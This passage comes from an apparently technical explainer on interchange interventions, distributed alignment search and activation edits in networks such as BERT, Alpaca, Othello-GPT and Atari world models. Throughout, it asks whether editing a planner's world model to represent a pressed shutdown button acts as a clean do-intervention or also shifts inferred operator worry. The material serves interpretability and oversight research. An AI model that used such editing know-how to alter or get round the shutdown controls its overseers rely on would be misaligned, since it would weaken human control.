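For each of 13 relations in the tree, the researchers wrote a small causal model that computes the relation and uses it to get the final label. They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and, for each candidate site, swapped activations between all million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the label the causal model predicted. The causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network on such a set.

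They also required at least one swap in the set to change the causal model's label. Without this rule, an unused site could do well. In Network A, for example, h1 has no effect, yet every swap of h1 among the 100 inputs with x + y = 9 passes.

| | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Range for the other 12 relations | 5.5–21.4% | 0.4–2.5% |

*Largest set on which all swaps agree, as a share of 1,000 examples.*

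BERT's best result came from its fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Probes could detect the same relation at nearly every position the researchers tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

The large gap between the networks is good evidence that BERT uses something close to this relation on many inputs, but the evidence for the exact variable is weaker. A set of 383 examples contains about 73,000 pairs, and the rule requires only one of them to change the label. Each figure also comes from the best of many candidate sites. A rival causal model that combined the object phrases with one extra word, the subject noun of the first sentence, reached 37.2%, slightly less than the original.

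Researchers still use both the test and the idea of sorting inputs by which swaps agree. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses interchange interventions to study how the language model Llama adds. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues develop the sorting into a way to find what is wrong with a hypothesis. They trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate the formula "(a and b) or c", where each letter is true or false, and the model was right 99.7% of the time. One site seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped the inputs, the hypothesis worked best on a group made up mostly of cases where "a and b" was false, so the answer was c.

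The site could therefore have carried only c. Suppose a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time. A site that carries only c then gives a wrong output when the source's c is false and the base and source differ on "a and b". This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.375 ≈ 0.19, which gives an IIA of about 0.81. So a site can score near 0.8 even if it carries a different variable from the one in the hypothesis.

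### Judging swaps by the four requirements

The swap test is most informative about whether effects follow by the usual mechanisms, which is one of the four requirements for a do-intervention. To pass with many different bases, the network has to combine the new P with each base's own z. An edit that only wrote in a final answer would fail, as swapping h2 does in Network A. Passing also shows indirectly that P took the new value, because the later layers compute the correct output for P = 9.

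However, the test covers only effects that reach the output. After the swap in Network B, the middle layer is (9, 6, 3) and the output is 12, but h2, which normally equals the sum, is still 6. Suppose the causal model included a running total, aligned with h2. Then do(P = 9) should make that total 12, not 6, so the causal model would not be a constructive abstraction of the network, even though the IIA for P would still be 100%. If another part of the network used h2, perhaps to test whether the sum exceeds 10, it would use 6 instead of 12.

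*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) states the limitation in general terms: IIA uses only the hypothesis's predicted output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. Two causal models that predict the same outputs therefore always get the same score.

This is a serious weakness when testing for backtracking. In the adder, the causes of P are the inputs x and y, which the experimenter holds fixed, so the swap cannot change them. In a world model, the latent state that the experimenter edits may contain both the button and the operator's worry. As the operator example showed, checking only whether the system shuts down cannot reveal a change in worry. Copying the *entire* latent state from a run where a worried operator presses the button into a base run where the operator is calm would therefore pass every time, even though it makes the operator worried.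 The causal model with the arrow between worry and button reversed would also score 100%. To detect the error, an experimenter has to decode the worry after the edit or check an output that depends on it.

The test gives the same partial protection against changes to unrelated variables. Because the output depends on z, swapping the adder's whole middle layer would give 15 instead of the 12 that the hypothesis predicts, so the test would detect the change in z. In the shutdown case, the cut-cable test described earlier would help in the same way, because swapping in the whole state from a source with an intact cable would wrongly shut the system down. These tests don't check anything the network tracks but doesn't use for the tested output.

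A swap may produce the correct output in the wrong way, through activations that the network normally ignores, as a later case with a carry digit shows.

### Swaps and arbitrary do-interventions

The do-operator can set a variable to any value in its range, but a swap can use only activations that the network produces for some real input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a swap, or interchange intervention, as a do-intervention whose value comes from running the model on a source input. It calls the relation that swaps can establish *interchange abstraction*, which is the condition for constructive abstraction restricted to values that the network generates.

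In *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the same restriction comes from how researchers build the translation from activations to values. For example, they run the network on (4, 5, 6), record the activations at the site, and assign them the value P = 9. If two inputs with different values of P produced the same activations, no consistent translation would exist and the hypothesis would fail. Activations that no input produces get no value, so the causal model makes no prediction about them.

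Swapping activations can miss errors at values of h1 that no input produces. Suppose Network B's output layer treated any h1 above 18 as 18. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so all million swaps would still pass. But setting h1 to 25 with the base (1, 2, 3) would give 18 + 3 = 21, while do(P = 25) should give 28.

For a shutdown button, a swap can take the value "pressed" from any run in which the button is really pressed. But planners may use edits other than swaps. Adding the engineer's difference vector to the latent state of a calm day may produce activations that the network has never generated, and a perfect IIA on swaps doesn't guarantee that such an edit acts as a do-intervention.

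Swaps can also create new or rare combinations of activations. The 9 swapped into h1 comes from a real input, but no input produces the whole layer (9, 6, 3). Similarly, most presses in the logs come from worried operators, so putting a pressed button in a calm state gives the rest of the network a combination it has rarely received.

Muratore and Mathis tested edits that need no source input. An experimenter lists the possible answers and requests one, and the method changes a small part of the activations to produce it. After they trained this part for swaps and requests together, the edits produced the requested answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. Some requests were for readings that no prompt in the data produced, which swaps cannot test. The score still depends only on the model's answer, so an edit that also changed the causes of the chosen variable could pass.

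## Finding a variable spread across many neurons in Alpaca

In Network B, the adder that passed the swap test, a single activation held x + y and nothing else. Trained networks rarely isolate a variable this way. One variable may affect many activations, each of which also carries parts of other variables, so no set of neurons holds the variable alone. The variable can still occupy a direction in the space of activations, or a subspace spanned by several directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such a subspace by training.

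Their smallest example is a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its middle layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

- h1 = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h2 = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose we hypothesize that h1 holds a. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting a to 1 should give "true". The middle layer is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping h1 gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network answers "false". The swapped value is too low because it also includes −0.34 from the source's b.

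The other 15 combinations of base and source give the predicted answer, so h1 has an IIA of 94% even though it mixes the two inputs. A site the network doesn't use would have an IIA of 75%.

DAS makes the swap in rotated coordinates. Here the correct coordinates are y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals a, and y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equals b.

1. Rotate both sets of activations. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source (1, 1).
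2. Replace the base's y1 by the source's, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate back, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. Finish the run. The sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true", as predicted.

All 16 combinations now pass. The variable a lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which uses both neurons.

### Training only the rotation

For a layer with any number of activations, let R be a rotation matrix, and let P be the matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. With I for the identity matrix, the edited activations are

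h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − P) R h_base + P R h_source ]

Nobody knows R in advance for a trained network, so DAS learns it. It draws a base and a source, makes the swap with the current R, and compares the network's output probabilities with the causal model's answer. It then adjusts R by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher chooses the layer and the number of coordinates.

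Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). They hypothesised that the network computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. The best learned alignment had an IIA of 100% on its training data, while the best one found by searching through groups of neurons had 60%.

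In another experiment, which bears directly on backtracking, a version of BERT compared sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesised variable was whether the first word entails the second, and DAS again reached 100%. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, and it split the subspace into parts that identify the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%.

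The subspace therefore held the words, from which later layers could compute the relation. Swapping it replaces the causes of the relation, which an intervention on the relation should leave unchanged. In the equality network, the same attempt to split the subspace got only 51%, about chance, so its subspace seems to hold the relation rather than the objects.

### Four ways to check a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount was between the two prices and "no" otherwise. Alpaca got 85% right.

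The researchers compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- *Left boundary* has one variable, whether the amount is above the lower price.
- *Left and right boundary* adds a variable for whether the amount is below the upper price.
- *Midpoint distance* finds the midpoint of the price range and checks whether the amount is within half the range's width of it. The aligned variable is the midpoint.
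- *Bracket identity* carries the two prices forward as a single variable and compares the amount with them at the end.

These models give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but swaps can distinguish them. Suppose the base asks about $1.00 with a range of $2.00 to $7.00, and the source asks about $9.00 with a range of $3.00 to $8.00. Both answers are "no". The source's amount is above its lower price, and copying that fact into the base should give "yes", because $1.00 is below the base's upper price of $7.00. Copying the source's amount or its final answer would give "no".

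Alpaca has 4,096 activations at each layer and token position, so trying every possible subspace size would be impractical. The researchers therefore developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the edit mixes that share of the source's value with the rest of the base's. For coordinate number k, the weight is

sigmoid((k − start)/β) × sigmoid((end − k)/β)

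where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the learned boundaries "start" and "end" and close to 0 outside them. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the edges, and the final test rounds every weight to 0 or 1. Successful alignments used 5–10% of the coordinates for each variable, or roughly 200 to 400.

The researchers searched seven layers at each token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and kept the best of three training runs.

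| Causal model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 |

The left boundary model scored 18 points higher than bracket identity, the better of the two losing hypotheses. The difference is clearer in the comparison with random rotations, which both boundary models beat by at least 36 points and the other two models beat by at most 12. The result is little evidence of which boundary model is better. The two are compatible, because the one-variable version leaves open how Alpaca checks the upper price. Aligning two variables at once is also harder than aligning one.

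The alignments also worked on prompts outside their training data. The alignment for left boundary, trained only on the range $5.49 to $8.49, reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. Left and right boundary still reached 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the highest IIA was still 0.71, so Alpaca may use the same variables when it fails.

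### An edit trained to pass the test

In the adder, the experimenter chose the site before seeing what the swaps would do. In Alpaca, DAS adjusts all 16.8 million entries of the rotation until the edited network gives the predicted answers. A high IIA on held-out pairs shows that the rotation works beyond its training examples. But the held-out pairs use the same kind of prompt and the same causal model as the training pairs, so a subspace that produces the right answers through some unrelated mechanism can also score well on them. A high IIA on held-out pairs is therefore weaker evidence than the same IIA from an edit fixed beforehand.

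Tests on random networks give some idea of how much DAS training can achieve by itself. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were far wider than the input. In an untrained model of Alpaca's size, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, about the score from always giving the most common answer. They could just as well find a subspace that made the model favour the words "dog" and "give". The random model's IIA fell to 0% on the transfer tests that Alpaca passed, so those tests are the strongest evidence in the study.

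*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares trained and untrained edits. The language model Qwen2.5-3B had to choose between values that hold in different settings, such as inside a painting and outside it. An edit along the difference between average activations gave the alternative value in about 58% of cases, no better than a random direction. An edit along one learned direction gave it in 88% of cases, and an edit along four gave it in every case. Training may have found a variable that the averages missed, or it may have found some other way to force the answer. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but subspaces trained on one kind of setting also worked on most others, which favours the first.

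Training can also make an edit too strong. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied how a small Qwen model judges a film review by measuring the log odds of "terrible" against "great". Copying the whole final state from another review changes these log odds by exactly as much as replacing the review itself. Editing a single direction trained by DAS changed them by 3.0 times that amount.

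They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, T. If one part contributes 3T, the rest must contribute about −2T, so an effect larger than T doesn't show that the learned direction isolates sentiment especially well. The excess comes largely from an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, and training towards T instead removed most of it. IIA usually depends only on which answer is most likely, so an edit can score well even if its effect is three times too large. Such an edit could mislead a planner that uses a world model's predicted probabilities.

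Still, DAS can't produce whatever result a researcher wants. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, but on 64 held-out pairs, the swaps gave the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time for one version and 12.5% for the other.

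Such a failure does not prove that the variable is absent. As Wu and colleagues point out, the network may represent it in a way that no rotation can isolate, or nobody may have thought to test the right causal model. More flexible maps might find the variable, but they can also fit false hypotheses.

### Finding sites faster and specifying less

DAS normally needs a separate training run for every candidate site. *PLOT* narrows the search by recording how setting each variable changes the causal model's output and how swapping each site changes the network's output. It then uses optimal transport, which matches two collections with the least total mismatch, to pair variables with sites that have similar effects. Researchers can edit the matched sites directly or train DAS only there.

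| Task and network | DAS at every candidate site | DAS at sites chosen by PLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit addition, small recurrent network | IIA 0.991 in 55 seconds | IIA 0.991 in 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | IIA 0.896 in 510 minutes | IIA 0.875 in 25 minutes |

On the equality task, directly editing individual neurons without any rotation scored 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS, and took about 4 seconds instead of 184. The researchers also scored pairs that should change the variable separately from pairs that should not, so that an unused site would not score well just because editing it has no effect.

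*PLOT* warns that a high IIA supports the match between variable and site on the tested pairs, but does not by itself establish a causal abstraction. The search yields a recipe for changing activations but no translation from activations back to values of the variable, and the comparison of two routes needs both. For a shutdown button, such a recipe might reliably press the button without providing a way to tell from a latent state whether it is already pressed.

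Muratore and Mathis replace the complete causal model with a simpler "semantic program", which lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce. Suppose the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source question's fourth option is correct. Swapping in the source's position should change the answer from C to A. The program contains the labels in order and the rule "take the source's position", but doesn't describe how the model finds the correct option. The training targets come from the model's own output probabilities.

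At one site in Gemma-2-2B, this method reached an IIA of 90.8%, compared with 91.4% using prepared pairs and known correct answers. The learned subspace worked perfectly when the options had lowercase labels. With digit labels, the results depended on the direction of the swap: a digit-labelled source set the position in a letter-labelled base in 92–96% of cases, but a digit-labelled base followed the source in only 45–49%. The model seems to use some information outside the subspace when a prompt has digit labels, so the same edit sets the variable in some contexts but only partly in others.

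Their edits without a source input did much worse on the carry in addition than on the position of an answer. For the carry, they succeeded in only 63.7% of cases, where chance is 50%.

### Moving a sum from months to numbers

A learned subspace is more convincing if it supports predictions that were not part of its training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* gives a good example from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The researchers trained separate DAS subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either input worked in over 95% of cases. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the inputs in that feed-forward part.

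The model may count around a circle of 12 months, or it may add 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turn 14 into February. To find out, the researchers copied activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, using the subspaces for both tasks together. They had trained the month subspace only to change the named month and the addition subspace only to change the numerical sum.

Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem usually made the model give an answer ending in 14. If the model had already converted the sum to a month, there would have been no 14 to copy. Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer "February". For months, such swaps succeeded about as often as the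 model normally answers correctly.

These scores are lower than the near-perfect ones within each task, but they are arguably better evidence because the training never rewarded the transfer. The researchers also found independent support in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons, that write strongly to the addition subspace. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero left it at 86%.

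### Building the variable in during training

Interchange intervention training, which trains the network itself on swapped runs, avoids the search, because the engineer decides in advance which activations should hold a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the loss as a sum over pairs of inputs:

Σ Loss(causal model's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

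DAS compares the same two outputs, but here gradient descent changes the network's weights, including those that computed the source's activations. If the loss is zero for every pair, the causal model is an abstraction of the network. *CAuSE* (2025), which explains the decisions of multimodal classifiers in words, uses a version of this loss that compares probability distributions.

In a toy case, a network computes "a and b" from h1 = 0.45a + 0.05b and h2 = 0.05a + 0.5b, and outputs "true" if their sum is above 1. It is right for all four inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer. For example, replacing the value of h1 for input (1, 1) with its value for (1, 0) gives 0.45 + 0.55 = 1, which is not above 1, although a is 1 in both inputs and the output should stay "true". One training step on one failing swap made all 32 correct.

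Interchange intervention training can also improve a network's performance without interventions. In an image task, the top-left of four handwritten digits determines which of the other three to report, and the test uses combinations of digit and position absent from training. A standard network got 0% right on the test. A network trained with interchange interventions got 93.9%, with an IIA of 94.9%. When the training swapped digits only between the same corners of the image, and not also between different corners, test accuracy was 0.1%.

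Extra training data cannot replace interchange intervention training if the aim is a variable that someone can set. The two were compared on a task that Geiger, Lu and colleagues had used in 2021, with template sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". Adding sentence pairs labelled by the causal model gave BERT perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, while interchange intervention training brought both close to 100%.

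An engineer could use this training to give the shutdown button its own coordinates in a world model from the start. If the loss covered the operator's predicted worry as well as the predicted shutdown, it would penalise backtracking directly. This would require correct predictions for cases that ordinary logs rarely contain, such as a calm operator with the button down, and a simulator might supply them. An independent test would need situations and outputs that the loss did not cover.

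## Editing the board in Othello networks and the ball in Atari world models

An experimenter can push the activations in a direction that changes a probe's reading, instead of swapping in values from a source input. Researchers developed such edits on networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, and later tried them on world models that predict the frames of Atari games. In Othello, editing the network's representation of one disc has nearly the same effects as a do-intervention on that disc would. The Atari evidence is much weaker, partly because nobody measured where the edited object went.

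### Flipping one disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version trained without any games that started with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

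Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which the list of moves does not include. Small nonlinear probes could still classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations, with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To flip a disc, Li and colleagues kept the network and the probe fixed and changed the activations by gradient descent. Let x be the activations at the latest move and B′ the board with one disc changed. Each step is

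x ← x − α × (gradient, with respect to x, of the probe's error on B′)

where α sets the step size. After several steps the probe reads the new colour, and the network continues from the edited activations.

A do-intervention on a disc would change the legal moves as the rules require, but leave the past moves and all other discs unchanged. Backtracking would instead mean imagining a different game that could have produced the disc's new colour, which would usually change other discs too. The experiment can often distinguish the two because the researchers worked out the expected legal moves from a board with only that disc changed. They used two sets of 1,000 cases. In one set, no legal game could lead to the edited board, so backtracking would give no consistent answer.

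The score compares the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves and counts the false positives and false negatives. For example, if the legal moves are C3, D6 and F5 and the top three predictions are C3, D6 and B4, then B4 is a false positive and F5 is a false negative, so the error is 2. The average error after an edit was 0.12 on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. Since each wrong prediction adds 2 to the error, at most 6% of the reachable cases contained any mistake.

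After an edit, the network's predictions also reflected the rest of the board. One move can trap discs along several lines, and it stays legal as long as one of those lines remains. When Li and colleagues edited a disc in only one of the lines, the network kept predicting the move. An edit that only suppressed moves near the changed disc would have removed that prediction.

The evidence that other discs stayed the same is less direct. All 64 squares share the same activations, so editing one could change others. Penalising changes in the probe's reading of the other squares did not clearly help. The main score detects an unwanted change only if it affects which moves are legal.

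### Reading a variable and writing it

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler edit by relabelling the discs. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75% accuracy, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Each label therefore has its own direction, and flipping a disc requires only one addition at each layer:

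x ← x + α × (direction for "mine")

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector subtraction, undoing the latest flip | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Erased discs are a hard case for a network that backtracks. A played square never becomes empty again, so erasing a disc contradicts the list of moves the network has received. The network's predictions still fitted the board without the disc.

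The last row shows an edit to a cause of a disc's colour. Nanda and colleagues found another direction for "the latest move flipped this disc", and subtracting it should leave the disc with its old colour. This reduced the errors, but by less than editing the colour itself.

A probe's direction is reliable for reading a variable, but adding it to the activations may change other variables as well. Suppose a latent state stores the shutdown button B along u = (1, 0) and the operator's worry W along v = (0.6, 0.8), so that the activations are Bu + Wv. The probe that reads B and ignores W has weights w = (1, −0.75). To raise its reading by 1, an engineer adds 0.64w:

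0.64w = (0.64, −0.48) = u − 0.6v

The edit presses the button and also lowers the operator's worry by 0.6. Adding u would have changed only the button, but finding u requires knowing how the network stores worry. In Othello, such overlaps seem too small to affect many legal moves. They could easily be larger for a button and a worry that nearly always occurred together in training.

### The same direction under different rules

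In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on games from two sets of rules. One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. DelFlank removes trapped discs from the board and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.

The researchers trained separate linear probes for the two games, then edited the board in one game using the direction from the other game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even when the two games' directions were not very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the average similarity to classic Othello was about 0.95 for NoMidFlip but only 0.67 for DelFlank.

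This is good evidence that an edit produces its effects through the network's usual mechanisms. The same disc can make different moves legal in classic Othello and in DelFlank, so a direction that merely promoted particular moves would probably have promoted wrong ones in the other game.

A third variant, Iago, kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the words for the squares. Its probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to those of classic Othello, no more than chance. After a suitable rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The network therefore stores the two boards in the same form but in different directions, so an edit vector found with one vocabulary may do nothing with another.

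### When later layers restore the old value

All of these edits changed several layers. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but at the next layer the probe read the old colour again. The network stopped restoring the old colour only after they repeated the edit at later layers.

A transformer, the kind of network used here, keeps a separate set of activations for each move in the list. Each layer adds its results to these activations and can read those of all earlier moves. The Othello edits changed only the activations at the latest move. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li and colleagues explain that the unedited activations of earlier moves carry the original facts into later layers. They suggest that a future method might achieve a strong effect by editing the activations of all moves at a single layer. Nanda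 and colleagues add two possible explanations. Later layers may still use information that earlier layers wrote at the same move, or the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance.

A toy example shows how quickly an edit can fade. Suppose each layer sets a disc's value to the average of its value at the previous layer and the value implied by the list of moves. If the moves imply 0 and an edit sets the value to 1 at layer 4, layers 5 to 8 hold 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. Setting the value to 16 at layer 4 would leave 1 at layer 8, but the layers in between would receive values far outside their normal range, which can cause other errors. Setting the value to 1 at layer 4 and again at every later layer avoids both problems.

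Othello-GPT holds several copies of a disc's colour, one per layer, and computes each copy partly from the moves. Overwriting one copy is a do-intervention on that copy alone, because the network still computes the later copies as before. By definition, a do-intervention on the disc's colour must also replace the function for every later copy that the network uses. Repeated gradient edits come close to this, since they push each copy towards the same reading whatever it was before. Adding a fixed vector only shifts each copy, so the result still depends partly on the moves.

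Results from editing single layers suggest that repeated edits do not work simply by writing in the answer near the output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took two possible next moves in the same game and edited the board that follows one to match the board that follows the other. Edits at single middle layers often changed the predictions as intended, especially early in the game. Edits at either of the last two layers had no effect, although linear probes there read the board with 99.5% accuracy. The successful edits must therefore work through later layers that compute the moves.

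Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their edits at layer 4. Earlier layers do not represent the board reliably, and edits to only the deepest layers leave the network too little computation to use the edited board. Hazineh and colleagues also tested a single-layer network. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time and a probe could read its representation of the board, but editing that representation did not change its moves.

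The right layer to edit depends on which variable the experimenter sets. Chawla and colleagues shifted the activations that encode which game is being played, using move sequences that are legal in both classic Othello and DelFlank. A shift at layer 2 made DelFlank's moves more likely and raised the accuracy of a DelFlank board probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. A shift at layer 5 had almost no effect on the moves, probably because the network had already computed the classic board by then.

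The network may also compute its answer without using the edited variable. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where probes read the whole board correctly. Edits to the board still worked at that stage of the game, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network was still using the board.

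### Shifting the ball in Breakout

Othello-GPT predicts moves from a complete record of the game, while the world models used for planning usually have to predict images. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied two such models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion, gradually removing noise from an image.

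In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Zhang trained linear probes to read the score and the positions of the ball and paddle, and took the true values from the game's memory. The table gives the best R² for each, where 1 means a perfect reading, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
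|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect probe results for the paddle and the game score reveal the least about the models, because a linear probe can read both straight from the pixels. Under the 2025 definition of Li and colleagues, a network has *learned* a world model only if an equally simple function could not already read it from the input. Only the ball meets this condition, because a linear probe cannot read it from the pixels. Even for the ball, the part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85. Both models encoded the ball more clearly in Pong, with R² of at least 0.95.

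Zhang then edited IRIS on Breakout by adding a multiple α of a probe's direction to the activations at layer 5. Zhang measured the change in the model's next-token predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The correlation between the size of the edit and this change was at least 0.96 for every property tested. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

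The result shows that later layers respond to changes along these directions, but not that the ball moved as requested. The KL divergence would also rise if the ball moved the wrong way or vanished, or if some bricks changed colour.

The high correlation also adds little evidence. For small edits, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size in any direction that affects the output. If edit sizes are evenly spread between 0 and some maximum, the correlation between size and its square is √(15/16) ≈ 0.97. A random direction might therefore give an equally high correlation, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison.

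The size of the effect is more informative. At α = 40, the KL divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 3 percentage points for the ball and 13 for the paddle. If the edit had reliably moved the ball to another part of the screen, the tokens that depict it should have changed much more. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's, and acknowledges that shifting activations along one direction is a coarse intervention.

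### Following the ball into later frames

In a proper test, the experimenter would choose a specific change, such as moving the ball ten pixels to the right. They would edit the latent state to make that change, run the model forward for several frames, and locate the ball in each one. For comparison, they could make the same change in the real game's memory and continue with the same actions.

Under a do-intervention, the ball appears ten pixels to the right and keeps its old velocity. The paddle stays where the player's actions put it. The bricks and the score stay the same until the displaced ball hits something the original ball would have missed, or vice versa. The paddle matters most for detecting backtracking, because good players keep it near the ball. An edit that relied on this correlation would move the paddle as well, just as the difference vector made the operator worried.

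Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a test in *RolloutFaith*. They edit a world model's activations for one predicted frame, then let the model continue with the same actions and random noise as an unedited copy. They first planned to follow the ball in Breakout. A detector found the ball in 86.4% of the frames predicted by DIAMOND, 5.1% of those from a version of STORM whose training was interrupted, and none of those from DreamerV3. Because the ball was usually missing from two of the three models' predictions, they switched to another game.

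They ended up with three tasks:

- Crafter, a survival game on a grid;
- Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole;
- CoinRun, a platform game.

The reference edit, which replaced the activations with those computed using the real observation, improved the match with the real frames over the next eight steps in all nine pairings of model and task, by 0.9 to 10.8 percentage points. Edits based on two kinds of linear probe did much worse. Only three of their 18 results were gains of more than 1 point, and the largest was 2.25.

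Even a good correction can fade quickly. In one CoinRun example with STORM, the reference edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. The researchers also tested eight other methods that learn corrections from a few dozen examples at most. Across all ten methods and nine pairings, 25 of the 90 combinations helped on validation data but did harm on new test data.

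Yao and colleagues tested how an edit persists by restoring single parts of the state to their unedited values one step later. In DIAMOND, the effect persisted mostly through the newest frame. In DreamerV3 it persisted through the recurrent memory, and in STORM through both the current latent state and the stored history. Editing a planner's world model to hold a button down therefore requires knowing which part of the model would carry the button's old position forward, as the earlier moves did with the old board in Othello.

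These experiments still do not test a do-intervention on one variable. The edits are meant to correct wrong predictions, so their target is always the true state of the game. A do-intervention often has to set a variable to a false value, such as "pressed" for a button that nobody has pressed.

### How reliably world models track physical variables

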